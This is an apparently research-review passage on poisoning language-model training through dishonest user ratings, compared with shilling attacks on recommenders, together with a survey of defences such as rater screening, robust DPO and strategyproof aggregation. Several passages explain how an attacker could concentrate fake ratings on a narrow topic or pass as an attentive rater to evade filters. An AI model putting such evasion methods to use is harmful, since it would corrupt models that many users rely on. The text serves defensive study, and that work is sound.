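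Unlike the operator of a collaborative filtering system, the developer of a language model can choose what feedback to train it on. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours the better ones. If the rule checks whether a sum is right, training uses no outsider's preferences that a dishonest rater could corrupt. The method is still open to attack if untrusted computers generate the answers. No rule can check whether a fantasy novel is worth recommending, but a company could use paid raters for such questions.

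A company that does use public feedback can filter it first. Eve's approval of one novel looks like personal taste, so a filter like the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues used might well drop it.

Further training may also erase the effects of an attack that gets through. Kongsilp built a judge that let a small model learn only from reactions in which the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained this way stayed close in performance to models trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work, although their lessons were still accurate. The lessons were scarce, and each night's training replayed only the 150 most recent examples. If accurate lessons lose their effect because there are few of them, a few hundred dishonest ratings could lose theirs too. This is weak evidence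 about large models, since each of Kongsilp's small models served one simulated user.

Theoretical work also suggests that a few ratings aren't enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a result by Nika and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments. They showed that an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing collection may need a large number of them to mislead the model. This fits the weak results of LLM Hypnosis on most open-ended questions.

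These differences mean figures from the recommender experiments don't transfer. A 1% attack got a film recommended to horror fans because of how item similarity works, so it doesn't show how 1% of the ratings would affect ChatGPT.

### Why language models may be more exposed

The strongest counterargument is that a language model's users all share one model, whereas an attack on a recommender can leave most users unaffected, as the segment attack did. The damage is also harder to undo. If the operator of a nearest-neighbour system deletes Eve's profiles, the old predictions come back at once. A trained language model has no separate record of each rating's contribution, so the company has to retrain it or restore an older version, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update.

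A rating can also affect answers that nobody rated. In multiple-choice tests, Hillel and colleagues' attacker made a model choose false claims, even though user feedback is often regarded as low-risk. They list the usual reasons for that view: other people's ratings dilute one user's, feedback changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can't write the answers they rate. In a recommender, a five-star rating for Eve's book can promote that book and shift its similarity to others, but it can't make the system state something false.

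Finally, users can express more to a language model than to a recommender. A MovieLens profile is a list of numbers from one to five, while a language model's user writes the prompt as well as rating the answer. An attacker could therefore try to change the model's factual claims or make it write insecure code. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden loyalties in AI systems, names dishonest thumbs-up ratings as a way for outsiders to shift a model gradually without breaking into the company. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a travel assistant that learns from ratings which flight providers people prefer. An airline that rigged those ratings would be doing something very close to a shilling attack.

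These arguments show how an attack could spread, but not how many ratings it would take. The four lessons below are easier to check against experiments.

### A small overall share can be a large local share

In Lam and Riedl's largest attacks, a small group of fake profiles supplied nearly all the ratings for one obscure film. For a language model, the equivalent of that film might be a rarely asked question. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million ratings, and 200 of them are Eve's, all on recommendations of fantasy novels. She supplied only 0.002% of the total, but if just 300 other ratings concern such recommendations, she supplied 40% of the ratings on that subject.

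The evidence on language models supports this indirectly, since the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in experiments by both Hillel's and Souly's groups. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a different kind of poisoned data depended on its share, not its count.

A direct test is missing, because neither Hillel's group nor Souly's varied the number of honest ratings on the attacker's own subject, which made some films easy to push and others hard. That number is also harder to define for a language model. A film has a definite set of ratings, but ratings of answers about detective novels, or about honest advice in general, might also affect what the model says about fantasy. The 300 in the example would then be too low.

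### Average quality measures miss a narrow change

There is good evidence that attacks on both recommenders and language models can leave overall performance scores almost unchanged. Lam and Riedl's attacks barely changed the recommender's average error. Hillel and colleagues' most effective attack, in which the attacker could edit the training data, lowered the model's score on a short general-knowledge test only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

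A larger test wouldn't help much. If an attack changes the answer to one question in 100,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has about a 1% chance of including an affected one. A shop can avoid this problem by monitoring the ratings of every item it lists, but nobody has a complete list of the questions people might ask a language model.

The operator can still monitor the feedback. *LLM-enabled Applications* proposes recording how quickly each source submits ratings and looking for sudden changes in the distribution of ratings, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region or range of internet addresses. This is similar to looking for bursts of ratings on one item in a recommender system, and it would presumably have the same weakness, since genuine customers can also act together, as the *Spore* players did.

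### Detectors weaken against new attacks

Evidence on poisoned text also supports this lesson. Draganov and colleagues reported that data filters that stopped known kinds of poisoning failed against their attack, even when the filters were given a full description of it.

Kongsilp's results show a similar weakness without any attacker. Kongsilp set a confidence threshold so that one version of the program that read users' reactions mistook at most 3% of negative reactions for approval. Kongsilp then retrained it nine times, leaving out one type of task each time, and tested it on the missing type. The error rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1%, and was highest for booking and ordering. A filter can therefore become much less reliable just because users start asking for something new.

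Evidence on dishonest ratings is missing because outsiders can't test companies' filters. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model keeps learning from a stream of claims, some of them false. A second language model checks each claim before the first one learns it. The paper mostly assumes a fixed attacker but also tests one who screens the lies beforehand.

The recommender record isn't uniform either, since SemanticShield, the detector by Li and colleagues, also did well against two attacks it hadn't trained on.

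### Limits on influence cost useful information

Limiting each account's influence on a recommender discards information from genuine users, and a similar limit on a language model could discard useful feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into good answers and asked models to correct them, with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. The gains were also large in real conversations, from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one, although the automatic scoring there agreed only weakly with a human's.

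Discarding feedback can improve a model when much of the feedback is careless. Defences for preference data differ in how much they discard and what they assume about raters.

### Finding unreliable raters

Companies often check paid raters with golden questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the real work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses them to give raters a reason to be careful, but notes that the link between better labels and a better model is unclear. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that raters disagree for legitimate reasons, so most comparisons have no correct answer.

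*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) handles disagreement between raters by assuming that each comparison has an unobserved true preference. The method estimates how often each rater gives each verdict for each possible true preference. It alternates between estimating the true preferences and updating these rater estimates, then adjusts how strongly each comparison affects training. This works when several people judge the same comparison, but a chatbot's user normally rates an answer that nobody else has seen.

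Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed a method for ordinary users. Golden questions don't suit them because the company can't control what they ask. Instead, the company shows each user two answers from two different models, one better than the other. If $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that the better model should win, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks its answer with probability

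$$\frac{1}{2}+\eta\left(\mu-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An attentive user ($\eta=1$) picks a given answer from a pair at the expected rate, and a user who clicks at random ($\eta=0$) picks it half the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, without using the text of the prompts or answers, and trains only on the most attentive users.

They tested this with 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons, training a model with DPO on the comparisons from either all the users or the top 80%. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

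| Prompts | Simulated users | Trained on everyone | Trained on the top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% careful, 20% mostly careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies, average 0.75 | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% careful, 20% mostly careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies, average 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

Removing a fifth of the users improved the model every time. Stricter filtering eventually made it worse because too little data remained, and the best cut-off depended on how many users were careless. The method also needs one model to be noticeably better than the other, so users see some worse answers. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help (59% with or without it), although perfect knowledge of who was attentive would have given 67%.

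Cai and Li modelled careless users, and a dishonest user could pass as attentive. Suppose Eve makes 50 comparisons, 40 of them carefully, and uses the other ten to promote her novel. If those ten favour neither model overall, her estimated attentiveness will be about 0.8, which is above average in the mixed population.

Screening raters also changes the overall results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two collections of human ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't reflect a real opinion, which would make the change an improvement. But a company that screened for consistency would be making a large decision about its model's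 values, perhaps without noticing. Screening for consistency also wouldn't catch Eve, because she always prefers her own novel.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some methods keep every rater and limit the damage from wrong labels, as robust matrix factorization does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a correction term for each comparison to the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty keeps most of these terms at zero, so the reward model can account for a few labels that don't fit without changing what it has learned from the others. The method assumes that wrong labels are rare. If Eve supplied most of the labels on a narrow subject, the method might treat the honest ones as outliers, much as the median fails for an obscure film when most of its ratings are fake.

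Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who reverses the labels on up to $K$ comparisons. They give each comparison a score for how much damage reversing it could do:

$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(y_w)-\psi(y_l)\rVert$$

Here $\psi$ maps an answer to a list of numbers, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta$ is a constant in DPO. The score doesn't depend on which answer won, so the operator can calculate it before training, even from corrupted data. The method then removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

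Neither version tries to identify dishonest labels, so both remove honest ones too. The operator must also guess $K$. If the guess is too low, more dangerous labels survive, and if there is no attack, every comparison removed is a needless loss.

Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how far an attack can move the average training signal, but this alone doesn't show that removing comparisons is better than doing nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and $K$ is 100. The 100 highest scores are all 1, and the next highest are 0.2. Without a defence, reversing the worst 100 labels moves the average by at most 100/10,000, or 0.010. With the defence, the simplest form of their limit is 0.014, most of which is the worst-case harm from removing the 100 comparisons. Without that harm, only the surviving reversed labels would matter, and the limit would be 0.002.

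On three public preference datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring ones. Most of this work concerns simplified models that adjust only the weights on a fixed list of features, with preliminary tests on small, more realistic models. Eve also differs from this attacker because she adds new comparisons on subjects she chooses.

### Rules that give raters no reason to lie

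Another approach is to combine ratings so that raters gain nothing by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. When raters' preferences differ in ways the system doesn't record, standard training in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Under this rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

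*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of successful lying. Suppose answers have two qualities, and there are two raters: Eve, who cares only about the first quality, and Alice, who cares only about the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and zero on the second. The system picks the answer with the highest total value to the raters.

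| What Eve reports | Total for A | Total for B | System picks | Eve gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.0 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| That she dislikes the second quality as much as Alice likes it | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

There is a proof that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a quality that nobody cares about.

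Preventing this completely can mean losing much of the possible value. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. With $k$ raters, every strategyproof rule can do as badly as $1/k$ of the best possible total value, so with 100 raters the guarantee could be as low as 1%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which such a rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

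Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median across raters, and chooses the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the uncertainty. The median limits how far a few raters can move the result. If 1% of raters are fake and all report the same extreme, the median moves only from the 50th percentile of genuine raters to about the 50.5th.

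The median has a cost of its own. If 10% of people care about a quality and the rest are indifferent, the median value is zero and the system ignores it. This again hurts people with unusual tastes. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Its guaranteed shortfall has one part that shrinks as raters are added and another proportional to

$$k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater. To keep this part constant with ten times as many raters, each rater would have to make 100 times as many comparisons. That may be feasible with a few dozen paid raters, but not with millions of users who occasionally click a thumbs up. The proofs also assume that a model can have any combination of the qualities, and they limit what one rater gains by lying alone. They don't cover Eve coordinating 50 accounts.

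*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers crowd workers who may lie over many rounds to gain influence or payment. Its weighting rule makes honesty each worker's best choice, and its total loss compared with an ideal rule grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The upper bound on average loss per round is therefore ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. Of these methods, this is the closest to Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, which also adjusts influence over time. But the limiter's guarantee covers a stated number of fake accounts, while a rule designed for workers who each act in their own interest doesn't obviously cover one person who controls many accounts.
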